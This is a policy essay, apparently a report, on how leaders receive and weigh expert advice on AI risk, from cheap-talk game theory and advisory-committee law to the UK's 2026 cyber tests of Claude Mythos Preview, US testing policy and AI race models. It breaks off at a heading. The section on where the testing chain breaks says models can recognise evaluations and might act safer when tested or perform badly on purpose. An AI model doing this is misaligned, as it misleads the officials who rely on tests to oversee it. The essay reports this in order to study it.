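Advisers who disagree about AI risk may still disagree after discussing it. In *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people in two groups. A "concerned" group of domain experts put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent, and a "skeptical" group, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12 percent. They worked together to find the events that would change their minds, but neither group moved much towards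 the other. Opinions also seem fairly stable over time. When the institute asked 264 experts and superforecasters to rate AI's likely impact again after nine months, 74 percent stayed within one point of their earlier answer on a ten-point scale.

A leader cannot predict advisers' opinions from their job titles. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* reported no systematic differences between the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists. A committee with one member from each profession may still lean heavily one way. Whether a government wants advisers who favour a particular answer or wants to avoid favouring one, it has to look at what each candidate has said.

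Asking an AI system instead would not help, because a minister who did so would see a consensus that human experts have never reached. Kauk put the 2023 extinction question to 241 language models. Their median answer was also 10 percent, but the middle 90 percent of answers fell between 3.5 and 15.8 percent. Kauk thinks the models probably reproduce an average of what people have written.

### What a leader can learn from an adviser with a known leaning

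A leader often knows roughly which way an adviser leans, and can adjust for it. In 1982 the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much information the adviser can still convey. In their model, the adviser knows how severe a danger is and the leader does not. Severity is a number s between 0 and 1, and the leader considers every value equally likely. The leader picks a response y and wants it to match the severity, so the leader's loss is (y − s)². The adviser wants a response that is higher by b, so the adviser's loss is (y − s − b)². Both know b, which measures the adviser's leaning, but the leader cannot check the adviser's report.

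Suppose b is 0.05 and the true severity is 0.30, so the adviser would like a response of 0.35. If the leader believed every report, the adviser would report 0.35. But the leader would expect that and subtract 0.05, and the adviser would then add more, so the leader can't trust any exact figure even though the two nearly agree.

A leader can trust an adviser who reports only rough categories, because exaggerating would lead to a response much stronger than the adviser wants. The leader's best response to a category is its midpoint. At the boundary between two categories, the adviser must be indifferent between the two responses, which requires each category to be 4b wider than the one below it, where b is how much stronger a response the adviser wants than the leader does. If the lowest of N categories has width w, the widths add up to Nw + 2N(N−1)b, which must equal 1, the length of the whole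 scale. Since w must be positive, 2N(N−1)b must be below 1, which limits the number of distinct messages.

When b is 0.05, the adviser can use three messages but not four, because three give 0.6 and four give 1.2, which is over the limit of 1. The cut-offs between the three messages fall at severities of 0.133 and 0.467. An adviser who sees a severity of 0.40 wants a response of 0.45. He prefers to send the middle message, which is the honest one, because it gets a response of 0.30, and that is closer to 0.45 than the 0.733 he would get by raising the alarm.

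An adviser who wants less caution than the leader produces the mirror image:

| Adviser | Reassurance covers | Middle message covers | Alarm covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants a response 0.05 higher | 0 to 0.133 (leader responds at 0.067) | 0.133 to 0.467 (0.300) | 0.467 to 1 (0.733) |
| Wants a response 0.05 lower | 0 to 0.533 (0.267) | 0.533 to 0.867 (0.700) | 0.867 to 1 (0.933) |

The cautious adviser raises the alarm over more than half the range of possible danger, so a leader who hears it cannot tell a moderate danger from the worst one. His reassurance is precise, because he would give it only if there was very little to fear. The less cautious adviser gives reassurance over more than half the range, and it is his alarm that is precise. A leader therefore learns more when a safety campaigner says that a new frontier model is harmless, or an AI investor says that the government should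 block one, than when either says what is expected.

At b = 0.25, even two messages are impossible, since 2 × 2 × 1 × 0.25 equals exactly 1. The leader learns nothing and picks 0.5 whatever the adviser says. At b = 0.05, the maximum is three messages, but the leader and adviser could settle into using two, or the leader could ignore the adviser altogether. In either case, neither would gain by changing alone.

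The lost detail does a surprising amount of harm. The leader's average loss is 0.083 without advice and 0.016 with three messages, but it would be only b², or 0.0025, if the leader let the adviser decide. Wouter Dessein, another economist, showed in 2002 that in this setting a leader does better to hand over the decision than to ask for advice whenever the adviser's leaning is small enough for advice to convey anything. This is an argument for giving some decisions to an expert regulator, but elected leaders have other reasons to keep them, and an adviser's leaning on AI may be large.

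### Two advisers who lean in opposite directions

Vijay Krishna and John Morgan extended the model in 2001 to two advisers who both know the severity and speak in turn. If both lean the same way, the leader learns no more from the pair than from the less biased one alone. If they lean in opposite directions, the leader always gains by hearing both.

Suppose the true severity is 0.40. A cautious adviser speaks first and wants a response of 0.45, while a second adviser wants 0.35. The leader announces that he will accept the first adviser's figure unless the second objects, in which case he will cut it by 0.10. If the first adviser claims 0.50, the second objects and brings the response down to 0.40. If the first adviser honestly claims 0.40, an objection would bring the response down to 0.30. Both 0.30 and 0.40 are 0.05 away from what the second adviser wants, so he gains nothing by objecting.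 The leader can therefore treat an objection as a sign of exaggeration.

The cautious adviser can get around this rule by claiming 0.55, provoking an objection and ending up with exactly the 0.45 he wanted. Krishna and Morgan proved that a single round of advice never reveals the whole truth, but that a longer debate with a chance of rebuttal can do so when the advisers lean in opposite directions. This result favours committees whose members argue over each other's claims, rather than ones that collect a statement from each member.

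It also suggests that a leader should worry less about how many members a committee has and more about whether anyone on it has both a reason to object and the knowledge to do so. Twelve executives who all want light regulation may tell the leader little more than the most moderate of them would alone. In practice they would add something, because real advisers know different things and make different mistakes, whereas Krishna and Morgan assume that advisers know everything. For AI, that assumption fails because the company's representative has seen the unreleased model's test results and the critic usually has not, so the critic cannot tell which claims to challenge.

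### Reputation, proof and hidden leanings

In Crawford and Sobel's model, the adviser speaks only once. Sobel later studied advisers who expect to be consulted again, and found that a biased one may tell the truth for a while to build trust and then exploit it when the stakes are high. Stephen Morris showed in 2001 that an unbiased adviser may withhold her honest view if a biased adviser would say the same thing, for fear that the leader will think she is biased. For example, a scientist who believes that an AI model is dangerous may tone down her warning if officials have begun to dismiss such warnings as alarmism.

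Advisers can also sometimes prove what they say. If a leader knows that a company has tested whether a model can help with biological weapons, and the company could share the results but refuses, the leader should assume the results are bad. Companies with good results will publish to avoid that suspicion, then those with middling results, and so on. Paul Milgrom and Sanford Grossman each described this reasoning in 1981. It fails if the leader doesn't know whether anyone ran the test, which is often the case with models a company keeps for internal use.

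The leader may not know the adviser's leaning, or may get it wrong. An adviser with undeclared shares in an AI company can pass off a vague reassurance as a precise one. People may also be more honest than the theory assumes. In a 2006 study by Hongbin Cai and Joseph Wang, volunteers played a version of the game for money. Senders revealed more of the truth than the model predicts, and receivers trusted them more than they should have.

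The model's most serious limitation for AI is its assumption that the adviser knows the severity and disagrees with the leader only about what to do. The concerned and skeptical forecasters still differed by a factor of more than 150 on the severity after reading each other's arguments. A leader cannot correct for that difference by adjusting for an adviser's known leaning, because nobody knows which group is closer to the truth.

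### Rules on balance and conflicts of interest

The Federal Advisory Committee Act requires a committee's membership to be balanced in terms of both its members' viewpoints and the functions the committee has to perform. The Act also requires safeguards against inappropriate influence by special interests or the appointing official. It doesn't define balance, and judges have been reluctant to define it for Congress. In 1983 a federal appeals court allowed President Reagan's commission on government costs to consist largely of business executives, reasoning that its task was narrow and managerial. In 1989 the same court heard a complaint that a food safety committee had too many members with industry ties. One judge thought the committee was balanced, another thought it wasn't, and the third thought courts had no standard for deciding.

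Courts can still enforce the rule in a blatant case. In 2020 a federal judge found that a presidential commission on policing, whose members all came from law enforcement, had broken the balance and openness requirements. He ordered it to stop work until it complied, and later allowed it to publish its report only with a notice that the commission had violated the law. By then the commission had finished most of its work. A lawsuit over an AI committee could easily continue past the committee's deadline.

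If a committee publishes its papers and meets in public, outsiders can do the job of the model's second adviser and object to a claim before the leader acts on it. But they need the facts to do so, and will not hear them if the committee closes the meeting to protect trade secrets.

Conflict-of-interest law looks at money rather than opinions. Many committee members count as special government employees, which means that they serve part-time and must report their finances, usually in confidence. It is a crime for them to take part in a particular matter that affects their own financial interests. There are several ways around the ban:

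- An official can waive it by certifying that the need for the member's services outweighs the potential conflict.
- Ethics regulations let a member advise on a matter that affects a whole industry, including her employer, as long as the employer gains no special advantage. This covers her job but not her shares.
- Broad policy advice, such as whether the government should promote AI, generally does not count as a particular matter at all.
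- An agency can appoint someone as a "representative" of an industry or other group, and the ban does not apply to representatives. Congress's auditors found in 2004 that some agencies had used this label for people whom they wanted for their own expertise.

The head of an AI company could advise a president on national AI policy without breaking the law, and technology executives sit on the president's council. In 2025, the White House gave David Sacks, then its AI adviser, a waiver for his financial interests in the field.

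The best evidence on whether financial ties change advice comes from committees that advise the Food and Drug Administration on new medicines, because their members vote in public. Peter Lurie and colleagues examined 221 committee meetings held between 2001 and 2004. At 73 percent of them, at least one adviser disclosed a conflict, but advisers with conflicts rarely recused themselves. Excluding their votes would usually have made the result less favourable to the drug under review, but would not have changed any majority. Genevieve Pham-Kanter studied votes from 1997 to 2011 and found that members with ties only to the drug's maker were more likely to vote for the drug, while members who also had ties to competitors were not.

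That last finding does not fully apply to AI. When a drug is up for approval, its maker and a rival company want opposite outcomes. AI companies also compete, but most of them share an interest in avoiding rules that would slow them all down, so a panel drawn from four rival laboratories might include no one who would argue for such rules.

Disclosing an adviser's bias may not protect a leader from it, although in theory it should, because the leader then knows how large the bias is. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, volunteers guessed the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some of the advisers earned more when the guess was too high. When those advisers had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, perhaps because they felt they had given fair warning. The volunteers allowed for some of the bias but not enough,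 and they did worse than those who had heard no disclosure.

Conflict-of-interest rules can steer advice by excluding some experts and not others. In 2017 the head of the Environmental Protection Agency barred scientists who held the agency's research grants from its advisory committees, saying the grants compromised them, but placed no similar bar on scientists who worked for industries the agency regulates. Federal courts ruled against the policy in 2020, but by then it had changed who sat on the committees.

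Committees can also show where their members disagree. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, describes how the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change works by discussion instead of voting, states its uncertainty in standard terms tied to numerical likelihoods, and records dissent. Bommasani wants NeurIPS, the largest AI research conference, to organise a similar process, but acknowledges that the conference depends heavily on industry money. If an AI committee published its members' individual estimates beside those from a wide survey, anyone could see how unusual the members' views were.

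### Industry capture

Critics of company membership argue that it lets an industry write its own rules, which is known as regulatory capture. They have made this charge against the American council, the EU's 2018 expert group on AI and France's committee on generative AI. Defenders usually reply that industry has the knowledge, which is mostly true for frontier models. A committee without developers could spend its time on problems engineers have already solved, or miss ones they have just found.

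People in the industry also differ in their views. Evan Hubinger, who works on AI safety at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10 percent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). The campaign group Palisade Research released interviews with 12 current and former employees of leading laboratories. One of them, Geoffrey Irving, compared humanity's chances to a coin toss. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Palisade admits the sample is unrepresentative, since it found people through its own contacts and those who agreed to talk mostly had something to say. Another interviewee, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, told viewers to be suspicious of her because a laboratory pays her.

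In Crawford and Sobel's terms, a warning from someone whose employer would lose money if the government acted on it should be unusually credible. Sacks saw Anthropic's warnings differently, and in 2025 he accused the company of spreading fear to obtain regulation that would hurt smaller companies. If he was right, Anthropic was biased towards caution, and its warnings conveyed only coarse information. A leader who does not know which way a company is biased cannot judge how far to trust its warnings or its reassurances.

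Company staff's knowledge is a good reason to question them closely, but it does not justify giving them a vote on the advice. A committee can call engineers as witnesses, ask for their test results, let outside specialists challenge them, and then write its recommendations without them. Governments that appoint company heads often get neither independent advice nor first-hand knowledge, because a chief executive has the largest financial stake in the company and rarely ran the tests.

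## How advisers get evidence about dangerous AI capabilities

A committee that wants first-hand evidence about a frontier model usually depends on a testing institute, which depends on the company that built the model for access. The institute runs its tests, officials turn the results into an assessment, and someone briefs a minister or a president. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) went through these steps in spring 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April.

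### A simulated attack in 32 steps

Anthropic let AISI test Mythos Preview before deploying it. The institute used capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in a computer system to retrieve a hidden "flag". No model could complete the expert-level challenges before April 2025. Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73 percent of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

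Each puzzle tests one skill, but a real intruder has to combine many. AISI therefore built a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones. Taking it over requires 32 steps, starting with reconnaissance, and AISI estimates that humans would need 20 hours. Each model could use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that it reads and writes. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack. It did so in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps across all 10. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

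A model that succeeds in three out of ten attempts could plausibly have a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent, because ten attempts are a small sample. Even a low rate matters because an attacker can try again. If each attempt independently has a 30 percent chance of success, five attempts give an 83 percent chance of at least one success.

A bigger doubt is how well the simulation matches real networks. The model started with access to the network, which had no active defenders, and it faced no penalty for actions that would set off security alerts. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own, but AISI could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. The model also failed to complete a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which focuses on industrial control systems. AISI cautioned that this failure did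 not prove much, because the model got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the network.

In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported results for a newer checkpoint (a later version of the same model) that the institute had received. The newer checkpoint completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. The rise from three to six completions of The Last Ones could be luck, since two equally capable models would differ by that much about a quarter of the time. The first completions of Cooling Tower make a real improvement more likely.

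### What governments did next

Eight days after Anthropic announced the model, two British ministers sent business leaders an open letter that cited AISI's tests. In *AI cyber threats*, Kendall and Jarvis (2026) warned that AI models were becoming able to do work that used to require rare expertise. Natalie Black of the communications regulator Ofcom also wrote to operators of essential services, linking to AISI's evaluation and telling them to follow the National Cyber Security Centre's advice.

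Britain used the results to help possible victims prepare, and neither letter restricted the model. AISI's work also reaches the developers. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that the documents OpenAI published with GPT-5.6, and those Anthropic published with its later models Mythos 5 and Fable 5, list several vulnerabilities that AISI found but none that its American counterpart found.

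US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent worried about what Mythos could do to the financial sector. White House chief of staff Susie Wiles took his concerns seriously and helped reopen contact with Anthropic, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). In June the administration placed export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Forlini (2026) reported in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that this effectively took both off the market until Anthropic had worked with the government to strengthen their security.

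The American institute appears to have run its own tests days before the models went offline, but Transformer concluded that those tests had little influence. It attributed the decision to a struggle among people the president listened to, including Bessent, Wiles, David Sacks and several business leaders. Officials in both countries therefore had test results from their own institutes, but only British ministers publicly tied their actions to those results.

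### Voluntary testing under the June 2026 order

President Trump signed an executive order on testing frontier models, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It gives the main role to security agencies. The Treasury secretary, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, the agency that protects civilian networks, must develop a classified benchmark for the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the NSA then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The agencies must consult several bodies, including the Commerce Department, which houses the testing institute, but the order does not mention the institute itself.

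The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities. A model that could help someone build a biological weapon but was poor at attacking networks would fall below the threshold.

Companies can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. Under the executive order's wording, the government could therefore see a model more than 30 days before public release, though news reports generally describe the period as the 30 days before public release. A previous draft allowed 90 days. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, called the reduction a minor win for the industry.

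A company does not have to ask whether its model is covered, hand the model over or let officials help to choose its early users. The order states that nothing in its testing section authorises a compulsory licence or permit. Refusing could still be risky because the government had other ways to keep a model off the market, as the export controls on Anthropic's models showed.

Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reported that policy specialists disagreed about the order. Dave Kasten thought the 30-day review was a reasonable compromise. Dean Ball called the order a mistake that would make licensing easier to introduce, and he objected to the government classifying the details of a supposedly voluntary system.

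Officials finished designing the voluntary framework within their 60-day deadline, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The White House chose not to publish the framework and had still not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

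People briefed on the framework leaked some of its contents to Axios (*Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework*, 2026). They said it covers only closed models, whose weights the company keeps private. A covered model must be state of the art and pose a national security risk, but the framework doesn't clearly define either term. During the review, the model must stay in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it. Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were as close to release as possible. This makes a model less likely to change after the test, but leaves less time to fix whatever the testers find.

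### CAISSI's lost directors and missing reports

The administration renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to CAISSI in autumn 2026. Its budget is usually $10 million, but half of a two-year government loan brings it to about $15 million this year. AISI still has almost six times as much money and more than three times as many staff, according to Transformer. CAISSI does have strong specialists, including its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, who used to lead work on model alignment at OpenAI.

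The Commerce Department's AI center lost two directors in four months. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started. Observers attributed his removal partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. In May his successor, Chris Fall, announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, including versions with weaker safeguards or none, as Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) reported. The Commerce Department removed its description of the agreements from its website the same month without giving a reason.

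Fall resigned in July. A Commerce official told Axios that the department had always meant his appointment to be temporary (*Scoop: Trump AI security agency head resigns*, 2026). Arvind Raman, who runs the unit's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, became acting director.

In June the Trump administration ordered the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading models, according to DIGITIMES Asia's *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, which cited the Wall Street Journal. Members of both parties objected. Republican senator Ted Budd wrote to the White House asking it to let CAISI publish again, arguing that its reports on security flaws in DeepSeek's models had helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products (Office of Senator Ted Budd,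 *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

The halt was partial, at least at first. In July, CAISI (2026) published a joint assessment with AISI of the Chinese model Kimi K3. CAISI also assessed another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, and judged its cyber capabilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released about four months earlier. The order therefore seems to have mainly affected reports on American models. In an August letter to the Commerce secretary, the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna (2026) complained that CAISI's latest evaluations of Chinese models no longer covered propaganda and censorship.

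On 12 October CNA carried a report that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISSI officials to report informally to one of its offices. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* also reported two opposing views of the change.

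Critics fear that the White House could alter or tone down findings to please the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research group, thinks the administration is treating model safety as a national security matter, to be handled in secret, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. Supporters of the move expect it to give CAISSI more prominence and perhaps more money. A White House official said coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown that the unit's leaders needed to be closer to decisions.

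The supporters have a point, because CAISSI had little influence where it was. Politico named seven officials who took part in the discussions when the White House first responded to Mythos, and Fall was not one of them. He held technical meetings the following Monday. The White House also did not name the unit among the agencies developing Gold Eagle, a new clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, according to PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months*. CAISSI also had little independence to lose, since the White House had already removed its director within four days.

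Both views could be right, because CAISSI's staff may be heard more often but have less freedom to report bad news. Unless the unit publishes its results, nobody outside the government can compare them with the president's decisions or tell whether officials heeded, softened or ignored a finding. A testing institute can work closely with a leader and still publish. AISI published its Mythos results even though its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser.

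A bill before the House would write CAISSI's role into law and raise its funding to $20 million. A more ambitious draft would authorise $100 million and have CAISSI license private auditors of frontier models. Neither would require the president to follow CAISSI's findings.

### Where the chain breaks

Testers see only what a company shows them, and the company decides when to reveal that a model exists. Kasten pointed out that Anthropic had been using Mythos internally for about a month before the American government knew of it. A review that starts 30 days before release does not address risks from a company's internal use of the model before then.

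Open-weight models are an exception, because anyone can download and test them. AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro this way. But by the time an institute can test a model without the developer's help, attackers can download it too.

Outside scientists cannot find mistakes in the government's benchmark because it is classified. The government has some reason for this secrecy, since a company that knew the threshold could train a model to score just below it, and a rival state could learn what American agencies look for. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reported that many in the industry do not know which models the framework covers or who will get early access to them. AISI, by contrast, published the weaknesses of its simulated network along with its results, so any reader could judge how far to trust the results.

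Test results also go out of date quickly. An official who briefed a minister on Mythos Preview in late April would have said it could not complete Cooling Tower, but by May a newer version had completed it. Results depend on the token budget too. The first version was still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens, so an attacker with a larger budget might have got further with the same model.

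Some of the tests are now too easy for the newest models. AISI also tracks progress with a set of smaller cyber tasks, which it uses to estimate the length of task a model can complete 80 percent of the time. It measures length by the time a human expert would need. Only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even though AISI limited it to 2.5 million tokens per task. Without that limit, success rates are too high for AISI to calculate an estimate. The limit allows AISI to compare models over time, but the resulting estimates understate what the best models can do. AISI is building harder simulations with active defences.

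Models can also recognise tests. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues showed models transcripts from both tests and real use. Given one of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, could pick out the test about 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for people. Newer models may well do better. A model that knows it is being tested might behave more safely than it would in real use, or deliberately perform badly.

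A success in a capability test is stronger evidence than a failure. A model can't fake a complete takeover of a simulated network, so completing one shows that it has at least that much ability. A model that fails may lack the ability, but it may also have run out of tokens, got stuck on an unrelated step or held back. Officials should therefore be most careful with reassuring results, including a model's apparent good behaviour.

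Leaders can also misunderstand test results when they are briefed on them. AISI found that a model could take over a small, undefended network after someone had given it access. A hurried minister might remember only that AI can take over company networks, or only that the test was unrealistic. Someone in the room has to know the test well enough to correct either mistake, which is a practical reason to let testers brief leaders themselves.

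### The evidence dilemma

Governments have to decide how to respond to a danger before they know how serious it is. The 2025 International AI Safety Report, which a panel of experts wrote for about 30 governments, called this the "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early, on weak evidence, may impose rules that prove useless or unnecessary, but if it waits for strong evidence, the harm may happen before it acts.

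Waiting can be risky because AI capabilities can grow quickly. In February, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that the best models could reliably complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, it would grow by about 80 percent during the 120 days that the White House task force set itself in October. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 have since exceeded the trend, though AISI does not know whether the faster pace will last.

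Acting early can also be a mistake. In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, a text generator primitive by today's standards, because it feared misuse. It released the model nine months later, having seen no strong evidence of misuse. Most of the dangers biologists feared from gene splicing did not appear either.

Scientists disagree about whether calls for "evidence-based" policy help or simply delay action. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell argued that a high standard of proof favours inaction, partly because AI companies control much of the evidence. They compared demands for such proof with the tobacco industry's calls for more research before regulation. They proposed that governments first adopt rules that produce evidence, such as requirements for companies to register and document their models and allow independent assessment.

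Bommasani and colleagues defended evidence-based policy in the journal Science the same year. They wanted scientific understanding, rather than hype, to guide lawmakers. They also wanted policies that would produce evidence faster, such as encouraging companies to test models before release and protecting outside researchers who look for flaws. The two groups therefore agree on much of what a government should do now, and differ more over how much it must know before it restricts a model.

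How much evidence advisers need before recommending a restriction should depend on what is at stake. Suppose that delaying a model's release would cost $1 billion, and would prevent $50 billion of damage if the model is as dangerous as some testers fear. The delay is worthwhile if there is more than a 2 percent chance that the testers are right. Three successful attacks in ten attempts on an undefended network might be enough evidence to justify that delay, but not a permanent ban costing far more. Requiring proof before any restriction in effect means demanding near certainty, however large the possible damage.

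It also matters whether a government can correct its mistake. It can end an unnecessary 30-day delay, and a company can withdraw a closed model that proves dangerous, but nobody can recall published weights. The case for acting on early evidence is therefore strongest for open models, which the American framework leaves out. But including them might not achieve much. GLM-5.2, which CAISI judged probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, came from a Chinese company with little reason to volunteer for an American review.

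## How leaders weigh warnings against growth, rivalry and public fear

A testing institute's report may show how dangerous a frontier model is, but not what a country would lose by delaying it. That loss depends on the economy and on rival countries, and leaders also have to think about voters.

### Delay as an inequality

The choice can take the form of an inequality. This one is an illustration with made-up numbers, not a formula that any government uses. A government should delay a model if

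p·r·L > G + q·V

The left side is the harm that the delay would prevent, which is the chance of severe harm (p) times the size of that harm (L) times the share of it that the delay would remove (r). The right side is what the country would lose by delaying. G is the lost economic growth, q is the added chance that a rival takes the lead, and V is the loss if that happens.

Suppose a government is considering a delay to reduce the risk of a harm that has a 10 percent chance of happening and would mean a loss of 100 units. The delay would cut the expected loss by 30 percent, from 10 units to 7. It would also reduce growth by 1 unit, and losing the lead to a rival would mean a loss of 20 units. If the delay makes a rival 5 percentage points more likely to take the lead, the expected loss from delaying is 2 units, which is less than the 3 it prevents, so the government should delay. If it makes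 a rival 15 points more likely to take the lead, the expected loss from delaying is 4 units, and the government should go ahead. The break-even point is 10 points, and the estimate of harm is the same in both cases.

| Assumptions | Harm prevented | Cost of delay | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case, q = 5% | 3 | 2 | Delay |
| Rival gains more, q = 15% | 3 | 4 | Go ahead |
| q = 5%, but delay removes only a tenth of the danger | 1 | 2 | Go ahead |
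| q = 15%, but the chance of harm is 25% | 7.5 | 4 | Delay |
| q = 5%, but the delay costs 3 units of growth | 3 | 4 | Go ahead |

Public arguments about AI risk mostly concern p, but r matters just as much. A delay removes danger only if someone uses the time, for example to strengthen a model's safeguards or patch the software it could attack. It also removes little danger if another country will soon release an equally dangerous model. A determined rival therefore weakens the case for delay in two ways, by raising q and by lowering r.

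Testing institutes can help estimate p. They have no special knowledge of q, which is mostly a question for intelligence agencies, or of V, which depends on what the rival would do with its lead. Computer scientists who recommend a delay are making assumptions about q and V, even if they don't state them. A leader who wants to know why two advisers disagree could ask each of them for all six numbers.

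The inequality treats a 10 percent chance of losing 100 units as no worse than a certain loss of 10, but a leader might reasonably accept a certain loss of more than 10 to avoid an irreversible disaster. It also counts only the country's interests and leaves out the effect on the leader's career.

### Why knowing a rival's progress can raise the danger

Rivalry can also change p, because developers in a close race have a reason to take less care. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which several teams try to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, and then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. A winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 70 percent chance of success and a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster.

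The teams also have a level of enmity, e, which ranges from 0, where a team doesn't mind who succeeds, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

If two teams have an enmity of 1 and a maximum capability of 2, and neither knows any team's capability, even its own, both choose full safety and the risk of disaster is zero. A team that cut its safety by one percentage point would be half a point more likely to win. But it would also add a point of danger in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, which would cancel the gain.

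If each team knows only its own capability, the risk rises to 33 percent because weak teams gamble. If both capabilities are public, the risk is 42 percent. The stronger team then takes only as much care as its lead allows. With a lead of 0.3, it chooses a safety level of 0.3, because a higher level would tempt the other team to skimp on safety and overtake it. With a lead of 1 or more, it can choose full safety without being overtaken.

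When enmity is low and cutting corners matters more than skill, making every team's capability public can be safer than each team knowing only its own. With two teams, an enmity of 0.5 and a maximum capability of 0.5, the risk is 67 percent if both capabilities are public and 78 percent if each team knows only its own. The risk is lowest, at 50 percent, when neither team knows either capability.

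Reducing enmity always helps. In the first example, halving enmity cuts the risk when information is public from 42 to 23 percent. Having five teams instead of two raises that risk to 67 percent.

In a theoretical model of an AI race, the front-runner becomes less careful when it learns that its lead is narrow, and can slow down when it learns that its lead is wide. This is awkward for advisers, because political leaders often ask them how far behind a rival is. CAISI answered that question when it compared the Chinese model GLM-5.2 with a four-month-old American one.

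However, not knowing a rival's progress causes less alarm in the model than in real life. The British scientists who studied the atomic bomb in 1941 knew very little about the German programme and assumed the worst. The model also includes no negotiations and no government that could order tests. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can interfere with the trust rivals need to reach an agreement.

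*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a later, bleaker model, in which fear of coming second makes competitors race however large the catastrophe is. Many people expect instead that a large enough catastrophe would frighten them into slowing down. The inequality suggests how racing could persist. If a rival would cause the same disaster anyway, r is zero and the size of L no longer matters.

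### Revenue and investment

President Trump sees the AI industry as an engine of the American stock market, according to WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*. Leaders have a reason to give growth more weight than it has in the inequality, because a president notices a fall in share prices the same day, while nobody sees a disaster that a delay prevented.

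The growth lost depends heavily on how long the delay lasts. Suppose new AI models add 12 units a year to the economy. A month's delay would lose 1 unit, and a year's delay would lose 12. The expected harm in the example is only 10 units, so a year's pause would not be worth it even if it removed all of the danger. A long pause makes sense only if the harm is much more likely or much larger than in the example, as supporters of such a pause generally believe.

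A delay need not stop all growth, since businesses could keep finding uses for existing models. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues propose that if automated AI research became dangerous, governments should encourage companies to move resources from the riskiest work to safety research or to spreading existing AI faster. That would lower G without giving up much of r.

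Investment seems to have held up so far despite the threat of regulation. After Democrats won control of Congress in November 2026, *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI* (Revell, 2026) reported that analysts still expected strong capital spending on AI in 2027. The analysts may simply have expected Trump to veto any strict law.

Companies can also build data centres elsewhere. *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026), from the libertarian Cato Institute, connects Google's announcement of a $15 billion expansion in Malaysia with opposition to American data centres. The institute is right that local bans can affect other places, but Google might have expanded in Malaysia anyway.

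### The rivalry argument and the replies to it

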